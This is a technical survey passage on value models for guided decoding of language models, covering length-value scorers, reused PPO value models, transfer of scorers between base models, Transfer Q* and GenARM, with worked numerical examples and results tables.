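The value model learned from a label at every token of each completion, but the search used it at most four times per response. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the scores could guide the choice of individual tokens.

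### The Length Value Model: labels that cost nothing

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the reward calls by predicting how many tokens remain in a response. The trainer labels each prefix of a finished response by counting the tokens after it.

Remaining length can run from a few tokens to over 32,000, which makes it hard to predict directly. Zhang and colleagues instead give every token a reward of −(1 − γ) and multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, where γ is slightly below 1. With m tokens left, the sum is

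−(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(m−1)) = −(1 − γ^m)

This total lies between −1 and 0 and rises toward 0 as the response nears its end. With γ = 0.997, it is −0.26 when 100 tokens remain, −0.45 when 200 remain and −0.95 when 1,000 remain. Zhang and colleagues set γ so that the total reaches −0.99 at the 99th-percentile response length, which is about 1,500 tokens for γ = 0.997.

The network learns the average of this total over the base model's completions. Converting that average back into tokens underestimates the average number of tokens left. If half the completions have 100 tokens left and half have 1,000, the average total is −0.60, which converts to 309 tokens, but the true average is 550.

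#### More samples, no bootstrapping

Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses to each prompt. On the common budget, their method uses 32 million generated tokens, 32 million labelled prefixes and no reward calls. Their prompts came from datasets of 1.42 million coding, 529,000 instruction-following and 103,000 math examples.

Validation loss fell with more prompts, more responses per prompt or more parameters. At the start of a response, the average relative error on math fell from 17.0% with 1.5 billion parameters to 9.8% with 32 billion. On instruction following, it fell from 33.0% to 17.1%. This error was measured against 64 fresh responses to each prompt.

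Zhang and colleagues got the best results with pure Monte Carlo targets (λ = 1), whereas the best or chosen values of λ in value augmented sampling and TC-λ were below 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to being able to compute a label for every position directly from the finished text. Labels that take little compute also make it easier to reduce noise by sampling more, which leaves bootstrapping with little benefit to offset its bias.

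They also found that shuffling all the responses worked better than keeping several responses to one prompt in the same batch. Responses to the same prompt provide overlapping information for training, much like prefixes of the same response.

#### A hidden bias from averaging within each response

Many trainers average the loss within each response so that long responses don't dominate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this changes the values the network learns, because the weight of a prefix then depends on the length of the response. In the example with 100 or 1,000 tokens left, if the prefix is just the prompt, the short response gets ten times the weight of the long one in the prompt's value, so the network would learn −0.32 instead of −0.60. Zhang and colleagues give every token the same weight.

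The argument applies to any reward that is related to length, because averaging within a response favours the outcome that comes with shorter text. Wang and colleagues divide each completion's loss by its length. Suppose half the completions from a prefix are correct and 4,000 tokens long, while the other half are wrong and 8,000 tokens long. The correct ones get twice the weight, so the value model would learn a value of 0.67 for that prefix instead of 0.50. Unfinished completions are the longest in their data, so the model's scores are probably too high. This does little harm to a search that only ranks blocks, provided the distortion is similar for each candidate.

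#### What the scores can do

Zhang and colleagues used the scores to shorten solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MATH500, guidance gave 47.5% accuracy with an average of 317 tokens. Asking the model to stay within a token limit and cutting it off there gave 39.7% with 333 tokens. On the easier GSM8K problems, guidance beat the same baseline by 1 to 5 points.

The printed rule has a sign error. It uses a negative β to shorten responses, but with values between −1 and 0, a negative β favours tokens that lead to longer ones. The measured lengths did fall, so the experiments must have reversed the sign of either β or the values.

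Scoring candidates at every step made generation 4.55 times slower. Skipping the scoring when the base model was already nearly certain of the next token reduced the slowdown to 1.90 times. Some training labels can be obtained without extra reward calls, but the resulting scorer takes as much compute to run as any other scorer of its size.

### Reusing the value model left over from PPO

PPO trains a value model alongside the language model, so a developer who has already run PPO may have a prefix scorer without generating more text or making more reward calls. *Don't throw away your value model!* points out that developers usually don't save or release this model.

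The leftover scorer doesn't estimate V because it learns from the tuned model's responses and its target includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each token, PPO subtracts c × log(tuned model's probability / base model's probability) from the reward, where c is the penalty weight. The scorer therefore estimates a prefix's expected final reward minus the expected penalties still to come, both under the tuned model.

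If PPO found the best possible model and didn't discount later rewards, the value model would learn the soft value with β = 1/c. In the two-token example with c = 0.5, it would learn A's soft value at β = 2, which is 0.477, instead of A's V of 0.25. The weight of 0.15 used for two of the tasks corresponds to β = 6.7. The match is only approximate because real PPO runs stop short of the optimum and the tuned model keeps changing while the value model learns.

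A developer could in principle use these scores to guide the base model, but the researchers used them to guide the tuned model, which has already moved towards high rewards. Even in the ideal case, guiding the tuned model doesn't produce the soft rule for a larger β. Applying the exact soft values a second time has the same effect as doubling the log-ratios from a tuned model, which gave B too high a probability in the two-token example.

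#### Missing settings

Common PPO settings also make the scores hard to interpret. Some programs rescale each batch of rewards by a different factor without recording it. Others adjust c during training and don't save its final value. A constant error in scale would only change the effective β, but a factor that varies between batches makes the value model fit a mixture of scales.

For sentiment and toxicity, the researchers avoided this by rerunning PPO with both settings off. They used an existing run only for the model that states background knowledge. For the chatbot, they trained with both settings on and had to leave the penalty out of the search.

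#### Results with a reused value model

The main experiments used the value model in a tree search, which explores continuations before choosing each token. A simpler method, tested for comparison, kept the most likely next tokens and sampled among them according to their value scores. This resembles the guided next-token rule but doesn't weight the scores by the language model's probabilities. The table shows how often continuations of negative prompts were positive, the perplexity of the text, and the average reward on dialogue.

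| Method | Positive text (%) | Perplexity | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO model, unguided | 52.4 | 3.57 | 1.72 |
| Next-token choice by value | 62.5 | 4.94 | 0.89 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0 | 3.80 | 1.70 |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7 | 3.42 | 1.75 |
| PPO with 10 times as many steps | 86.3 | 4.12 | – |

Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered the sentiment result by only 5.7 points, so most of the gain came from the search. On dialogue, the value model raised the reward by 0.04 with the search but roughly halved it without the search. Longer PPO training matched the search on sentiment, though with less fluent text. The search ran 50 simulations per token on sentiment, which makes generation up to 100 times slower by the paper's estimate. The extra computation during generation can quickly outweigh the saving in training data.

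### What a new reward or a new β costs

The table compares the methods by what they need for training and what a developer has to redo after a change.

| Method | Text | Labels | Needed from the base model | New reward | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, TC-λ | Labelled texts from any writer, or rollouts | One per text | Nothing, or samples | Relabel, retrain | No change |
| CD-FUDGE, value augmented sampling | Base-model rollouts | One reward call per rollout | Samples | Rescore, retrain | No change |
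| NADO | Base-model rollouts | One per rollout | Samples and all next-token probabilities | Relabel, retrain | No change |
| CD-Q | Any text | One reward call per text | All next-token probabilities | Rescore, retrain | No change |
| Regression on exp(β × reward) | Base-model rollouts | One reward call per rollout | Samples | Rescore, retrain | Retrain |
| Consistency loss for soft values | Any text | One reward call per text | All next-token probabilities | Rescore, retrain | Retrain |
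| Contrastive loss | Samples weighted towards high rewards | One reward call per sample | Samples and their probabilities | Reweight or resample, retrain | Reweight or resample, retrain |
| Q♯ | Guided openings with base-model endings | One reward call per response | Samples and candidate probabilities | Rescore, retrain | Recalculate from the predicted rewards |
| Retraining on guided text | Rollouts, then guided responses | One reward call per response | Samples and candidate probabilities | New guided text, retrain | New guided text, retrain |
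| TCRM, FaRMA, cut preference pairs | Existing pairs of responses | One human choice per pair | Nothing, or starting weights | New choices, retrain | No change |
| Value-guided search | Openings from several models, endings from one | One answer check per ending | Samples | Recheck, retrain | Has no β |
| Length Value Model | Up to 16 rollouts per prompt | Counted from the text | Samples | Predicts only length | No change |
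| Leftover PPO value model | Responses from the PPO run | Already paid for | Probabilities, for the penalty | New PPO run | New PPO run for the matching penalty |

"No change" means the trained scores stay the same when β changes. V still only approximates the soft value, and the approximation gets worse as β grows.

How much generation and scoring a new reward requires depends mostly on whether the old text can be reused. Base-model rollouts don't depend on the reward, so a developer who kept the 10,000 responses can train for a new reward with 10,000 reward calls and no new text. Q♯'s endings can also be rescored, but the old reward steered its guided openings, which may no longer resemble the text that guidance produces with the new reward. A large change in β may cause the same mismatch.

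## Using values trained for one base model with another

V is the average reward of the responses that the base model writes from a prefix, so it depends on the base model as well as on the prefix and the reward. A developer who replaces the base model therefore can't assume that the old prefix scorer is still accurate.

Suppose a stronger model replaces the old one in the two-token example. It chooses the first token with the same probabilities as before, but it earns the reward with probability 0.6 after A and 0.9 after B, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 for the old model. The old scores still rank B first, but the gap between A and B is 0.50 in those scores and only 0.30 for the stronger model. The table shows the results when the rule guides the first token with β = 2 and the stronger model writes the second unguided.

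| Scores | Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Old values | 0.405 | 0.72 | 0.109 | 0.014 |
| Correct values | 0.313 | 0.69 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

Decoding with the old scores gives slightly more reward but three times the divergence, and it reaches less than half the maximum J. Lowering β to 1.2 would correct this example exactly, because 1.2 × 0.50 equals 2 × 0.30. With dozens of candidates, the gaps would rarely all be wrong by the same factor, so changing β would rarely correct all of them.

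Soft values have the same problem, since they also average over the base model's completions. Reusing the old values gives B a probability of 0.358 instead of the correct 0.259.

The ranking of candidates can also differ between base models. Suppose a solution to a math problem can open in two ways, which both models choose equally often. Opening A starts a long calculation, and opening B starts a shortcut that relies on a theorem. The weaker model often misapplies the theorem, so it succeeds 50% of the time after A and 20% after B. The stronger model succeeds 70% of the time after A and 95% after B. Without guidance, the stronger model solves the problem 82.5% of the time.

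| Scores used to guide the stronger model | Success with β = 2 (%) | Success with β = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's values | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| Its own values | 85.6 | 93.1 |

Here the old scores are worse than no guidance, and a larger β makes them more harmful.

### How far a value can move

When the reward lies between 0 and 1, there is a limit on how much a value can change. Let p be the old model's distribution over completions of a prefix and q the new model's. The change in value is

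sum over completions y of (q(y) − p(y)) × r(y)

This sum is largest when the reward is 1 for every completion that the new model favours and 0 for all the others. It then equals the total variation distance between p and q, which Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits to the square root of half the KL divergence:

|V under new model − V under old model| ≤ √(KL / 2)

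A KL divergence of 0.1 allows a candidate's value to change by up to 0.22. The guided rule uses the difference between two candidates' values, which can move in opposite directions, so the difference can change by up to 0.45. With β = 2, that could make the odds between the two tokens wrong by a factor of 2.4.

The bound can be close to the actual change. If the second token in the two-token example has only two possible values, the KL divergence after A, averaged over the old model's text, is 0.25. The bound is then 0.36, and the actual change is 0.35.

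For real models, the bound is usually too loose to help. The KL divergence of a completion adds up over its tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives 2. The bound is then 1, which is uninformative because expected rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that. Even tuning a model on a reward can push the divergence past 2. Mudgal and colleagues used a DPO-tuned model whose responses had a divergence of about 2.5 from the original's. However, a large divergence doesn't prove that the values changed, since two models might solve the same problems in completely different words.

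Values late in a response are generally safer to reuse, because less text remains for the models to write differently. Once the response is finished, its value is the reward, which is the same whichever model wrote it. Early values are therefore the most likely to be wrong, and they also have the most influence on the response.

### The controlled decoding transfer tests

To find out how often a scorer would need retraining if the base model changed frequently, Mudgal and colleagues took CD-Q scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS and used them, unchanged, with two larger models from the same family. They used the scorers to guide PaLM 2-S towards longer responses and PaLM 2-XS towards more helpful and less harmful ones. In both tests, CD-Q did about as well as best-of-n. They concluded that the scorer is robust and generalises well to other base models.

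They also added blockwise CD-Q to the DPO-tuned model, which had not been used to train the prefix scorer. With 8 samples per block, the total KL divergence was about 5, half from DPO and half from the scorer. This gave about the same tradeoff as 32 samples per block on the untuned model. With 4 samples, the combination only matched DPO followed by best-of-4, which needs no prefix scorer.

These tests are good evidence that a scorer can remain useful after a change of model, but they don't measure how much worse it becomes. That would require training a second scorer on the new model's text and comparing the two at the same divergence. Checking whether the transferred scorer matches best-of-n is a poor substitute. On helpfulness and harmlessness, CD-Q matched best-of-n with PaLM 2-XS but not with PaLM 2-XXS, the model it was trained for. The scorer is unlikely to fit an unfamiliar model better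 than its own, so whether it matches best-of-n must depend on something besides the accuracy of its values.

Blockwise selection also hides the errors that matter most in tokenwise guidance, because the new model writes the candidate blocks and the scorer only ranks them. In the two-token example, B ranks above A under both the old and new values, so keeping the higher-ranked candidate would work equally well with either set. The researchers used blockwise selection for the DPO test, and in their original length test only the blockwise version of CD-Q matched best-of-n.

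The length reward is especially easy to transfer. A response that has ended can't get any longer, so a block that ends the response always has a lower value than an equally long block that continues, whichever model generates them. A scorer could therefore rank many blocks correctly by recognising the end-of-sequence token.

### Different vocabularies and unfamiliar prefixes

All the models in those tests came from one family. Moving a scorer between families raises a practical problem, because each family divides text into tokens differently. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a workaround for a small reward model that guides a larger one:

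1. Take the reward model's k most likely next tokens and convert them to text.
2. Split that text into tokens from the larger model's vocabulary.
3. Add the reward model's scores to the larger model's scores for those tokens.

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents converting the reward model's token bonuses to the larger model's vocabulary as a way to keep the two models interchangeable, but the conversion loses information. If the reward model has a token for "unhappy" and the larger model splits the word into "un" and "happy", a bonus for "unhappy" goes to "un", which also begins "unfair" and "unlikely". Any token outside the reward model's top k gets no score of its own.

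A scorer that reads text with a candidate attached has a related problem. It was trained on prefixes that end at its own token boundaries, but a prefix from the new model may end in the middle of one of the scorer's tokens. The scorer may also need to split the last few characters differently for each candidate, so candidates can share less computation. Comparing blocks of 32 tokens reduces these problems because only the end of each block is affected.

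Some scorers work only with the base model they were trained for. The network that Einbinder and colleagues trained, for example, takes its base model's internal activations as input, and another model's activations mean something different.

Even with a shared vocabulary, a new model may write text unlike the scorer's training data, such as long passages of reasoning before the answer. In Nikulkov's cross-dataset test, accuracy fell by about 18 points on unfamiliar responses, which suggests that such text can make the scorer much less accurate. Training on openings from several models, as Wang and colleagues did for value-guided search, would cover more kinds of text. It wouldn't make the values correct for all of those models, because a single model completed the openings.

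Experiments on agents that choose between whole actions provide some evidence that values transfer between model families. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) trained a value model on actions from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and used it to choose actions for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 0.44 to 0.50 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. With Phi-3-mini, the value model doubled the score on WebShop and raised it by 75% on HotPotQA. The gains may be smaller for GPT-4-turbo because the values fit it less well or because a stronger agent has less room to improve.

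*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) reports transfer in the other direction. A value network trained with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 let the 4-billion-parameter version solve a household task that it couldn't solve alone. The method adapts DQN, which takes a maximum over possible next actions, so the values depend less on which model acts next, as with Rashid and colleagues' scorer. Using such values with a weaker model carries a different risk, because they can be high for an opening that only a stronger model could finish.

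### Transfer Q*: completions from a tuned model

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, avoid training a scorer by borrowing a model that someone has already tuned. The method, Transfer Q*, is meant to replace V. At each position it does the following:

1. Take 10 candidate tokens from the tuned model.
2. Have the tuned model finish the response after each candidate.
3. Score the finished responses with a reward model.
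4. Multiply each candidate's probability under the tuned model by exp(score / α) and sample the next token.

Here α = 1/β, and the researchers set α to 1. The score estimates the prefix value from one rollout, with the tuned model as the base model. The values and next-token probabilities therefore correspond to the same model, which avoids the mismatch a transferred scorer would have.

The result is stronger guidance than the soft rule gives. Suppose the tuned model in the two-token example has reached the optimum for β = 2. It chooses B with probability 0.358, and it earns the reward with probability 0.71 after A and 0.96 after B. Applying the guided rule to this model with β = 2 raises the probability of B to 0.477. Chakraborty and colleagues aim for the highest possible reward, so the additional guidance is an advantage for them.

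They prove that the average reward falls short of the best possible one by at most KL/β minus a term that is never negative. Here β is the guidance strength used in tuning, and KL is the divergence between the reward-maximising distribution and the untuned model. In the two-token example, the smallest such divergence is log(1/0.35) = 1.05, so the limit is 0.52. The tuned model alone falls short by only 0.20. The limit is much looser for long text. If one 100-token response is better than all others, and the untuned model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.3, the divergence is 120.

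#### When the tuned model learned another reward

Often the only tuned model available was trained on a different reward. Chakraborty and colleagues handle this case, which they call indirect transfer, by weighting the completions. Both tuned models would be reweighted versions of the same untuned model, so the ratio of their probabilities for a completion is proportional to

exp(β × (target reward − old reward))

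With β = 2, a completion that scores 1 on the target reward and 0 on the old one gets 7.4 times the weight of a completion that scores the same on both. The constant of proportionality differs between candidates, so the decoder must estimate it from several completions per candidate. The method works poorly if the old tuned model almost never generates completions that score highly on the target reward.

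In synthetic tests, the researchers changed a reward model's scores, so no model tuned on the new reward existed. The weighted version had the highest average reward, and using the old tuned model without weights did poorly.

#### Conflicting results

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer on six combinations of models with roughly 7 billion parameters. For three of the combinations, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. Transfer Q* won or tied against the DPO-tuned model in 70% to 77% of cases, and against controlled decoding in 65% to 67%. The controlled decoding baseline was an approximation without the trained scorer, because the original code was unavailable.

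Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) later reached the opposite result in *GenARM*. They compared Transfer Q* with DPO on 300 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, and Transfer Q* won 31% and lost 64%. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported a win or tie 77% of the time on the same dataset. The base models differed, and Xu and colleagues sampled only 20 further tokens per candidate to save time, so the reward model often had to score unfinished text. Either difference could matter, but scoring complete responses was supposed to make Transfer Q*'s scores accurate, and the shorter samples often prevented that.

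Fully completing 10 candidates at every position of a 128-token response requires generating about 81,000 tokens. Even the shortened version took 131 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 7 seconds for Xu and colleagues' method.

### GenARM: a language model as the reward

In GenARM, the reward model is itself a language model, with next-token probabilities πr. Xu and colleagues define the reward of a response as the sum of log πr over its tokens. They train πr on preference pairs with the usual loss, which raises the total for the preferred response above the total for the other one. During decoding, token z gets a weight of

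π0(z | prefix) × πr(z | prefix)^β

This is the guided next-token rule with log πr as the score. One pass of the reward model scores the whole vocabulary, and training needs no rollouts from the base model.

Xu and colleagues prove that πr can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the optimum. They construct πr by giving each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). The proof covers distributions over finished responses, but the decoder rescales the weights at every token, which can produce a different distribution.

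Suppose each first token in the two-token example has two possible endings, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The construction gives A and B the same probability under πr because they have the same set of possible rewards. The rule then leaves B's probability at 0.20, whereas the soft rule with β = 1 raises it to 0.29. The exact πr counts every possible completion equally, however rarely the base model generates it. Its scores therefore don't depend on the base model, but they aren't soft values for any base model. A trained πr starts from an ordinary language model and is trained on a limited set of preference pairs, so it probably keeps some of that model's tendencies.

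The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with 7-billion-parameter models, GenARM won 48% of comparisons with DPO and lost 45%. It won 65% and lost 26% against ARGS, an earlier method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text.

### Small guides for larger models

Guiding a large model with a smaller scorer does not always involve transferring values between base models. In value augmented sampling, the 1-billion-parameter scorer was trained on the larger model's responses, and the GPT-3.5 test also used text from the guided model. GenARM is a harder test of transfer because its guide is trained on preference data, not on the larger model's responses.

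Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter guide on UltraFeedback and used it with three sizes of Tulu 2, a family of open models from 2023. They compared the results with DPO-tuned versions of each size. On the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the gap between the untuned and DPO-tuned models. This slight decline with size could mean that the guide fits larger models less well, but DPO may also gain more from a larger model. GenARM beat best-of-16 at every size.

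Guiding the largest model is also the best use of computation. If compute is proportional to parameters, a 7-billion-parameter guide doubles the computation for a model its own size but adds only 10% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues guided the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model with 7-billion-parameter guides for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they could change the balance between the two during decoding.

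*LLMdoctor* (2026) repeats the Tulu 2 test with a different 7-billion-parameter guide and reports beating DPO at all three sizes. At 70 billion parameters, its length-controlled win rate was 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for DPO. This difference is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points with 805 prompts. Both win rates are measured against the untuned 7-billion-parameter model, so they include the 70-billion-parameter model's advantage over it.

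The log-ratio method of Ding and colleagues transfers soft values from a small model to a larger one. The ratio between the small model's tuned and untuned probabilities reflects how the small model would continue, but the larger model writes the response. The same mismatch gives B a probability of 0.358 instead of 0.259 in the two-token example. Ding and colleagues limit this error by letting the larger model propose the candidates. Their printed formula for ranking finished responses divides one log-probability by the other instead of taking the logarithm of the ratio. This is probably a misprint, because the formula as printed would favour responses to which the tuned model assigns lower probability.

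#### Tests on Qwen3 and Llama 3

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report tests on newer models in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They trained value models on existing responses from two datasets, WildGuardMix and UltraFeedback, with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The value models therefore predict the reward for continuations by the datasets' writers, even when the value model is the same size as the model it guides.

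They used two losses. One gives every prefix the final reward as its target, as CD-FUDGE does. The other only requires the average of a response's scores to equal the reward. The table shows the average reward on 100 prompts per test, measured by a separate reward model from the same series as the one used in training.

| Test | Base model | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Final reward for every prefix | Average of the scores |
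|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-1B | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen3-1.7B | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

Both trained value models improved on the base model in every test, while ARGS and Transfer Q* reduced helpfulness. The comparison favours the trained models, because ARGS and Transfer Q* used reward models matched to the size of the base model.

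The averaging loss worked best, but it doesn't define a prefix value. In the two-token example, a scorer could assign 0 to A and B and twice the reward to each finished response. Each average would then equal the reward, but the scores wouldn't help choose the first token. The gain must come from how the network spreads the reward over similar prefixes, so these scores have no fixed meaning that would carry over to another model.

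Hu and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter value model to guide 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and a 3-billion-parameter one to guide Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the small value models guided the larger models effectively. They trained no value models above 4 billion parameters, so this test, like the one on PaLM 2, doesn't include a value model trained for the larger model.

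The method applies the guided rule only where the base model is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. In tests with models of equal size, quality peaked when the rule guided between 20% and 80% of tokens, and guiding more could make the text worse. When small value models guided larger base models, the best share was often lower still. Exact soft values would justify guiding every token, so this pattern suggests that the scores contain errors. Leaving the larger model unguided where it is confident may limit the harm from using values trained for a different base model, with little extra computation.

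### Retraining for the new model

How much a developer has to redo for a new base model depends on how the old model's behaviour entered the training.

| Training method | Needed for a new base model |
|---|---|
| Inherited labels on human-written text | Nothing new, but the values never described the old model either |
| Monte Carlo or TD(λ) on base-model rollouts | New rollouts and new reward calls |
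| CD-Q or the consistency loss for soft values | The new model's probabilities on the old text, with the old rewards |
| GenARM | Nothing new, but β may need adjusting |

A CD-Q scorer takes less work to update than a Monte Carlo one, because the developer can keep the old text and its rewards. The advantage shrinks if the new model often chooses tokens that are rare in the old text. If the new model has a different vocabulary, the developer would also have to retokenize the old text and replace any output layer that has one score per token.

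A developer can also reuse old rollouts by weighting each response by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. In the two-token example, rewarded responses after A get a weight of 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 and unrewarded ones get 0.4/0.75 = 0.53. The weighted average reward is 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, the correct value for the new model. In a long response the ratios multiply from token to token, so a few responses can dominate the average. The method therefore works better for a small update to the same model than for a switch to a different one.
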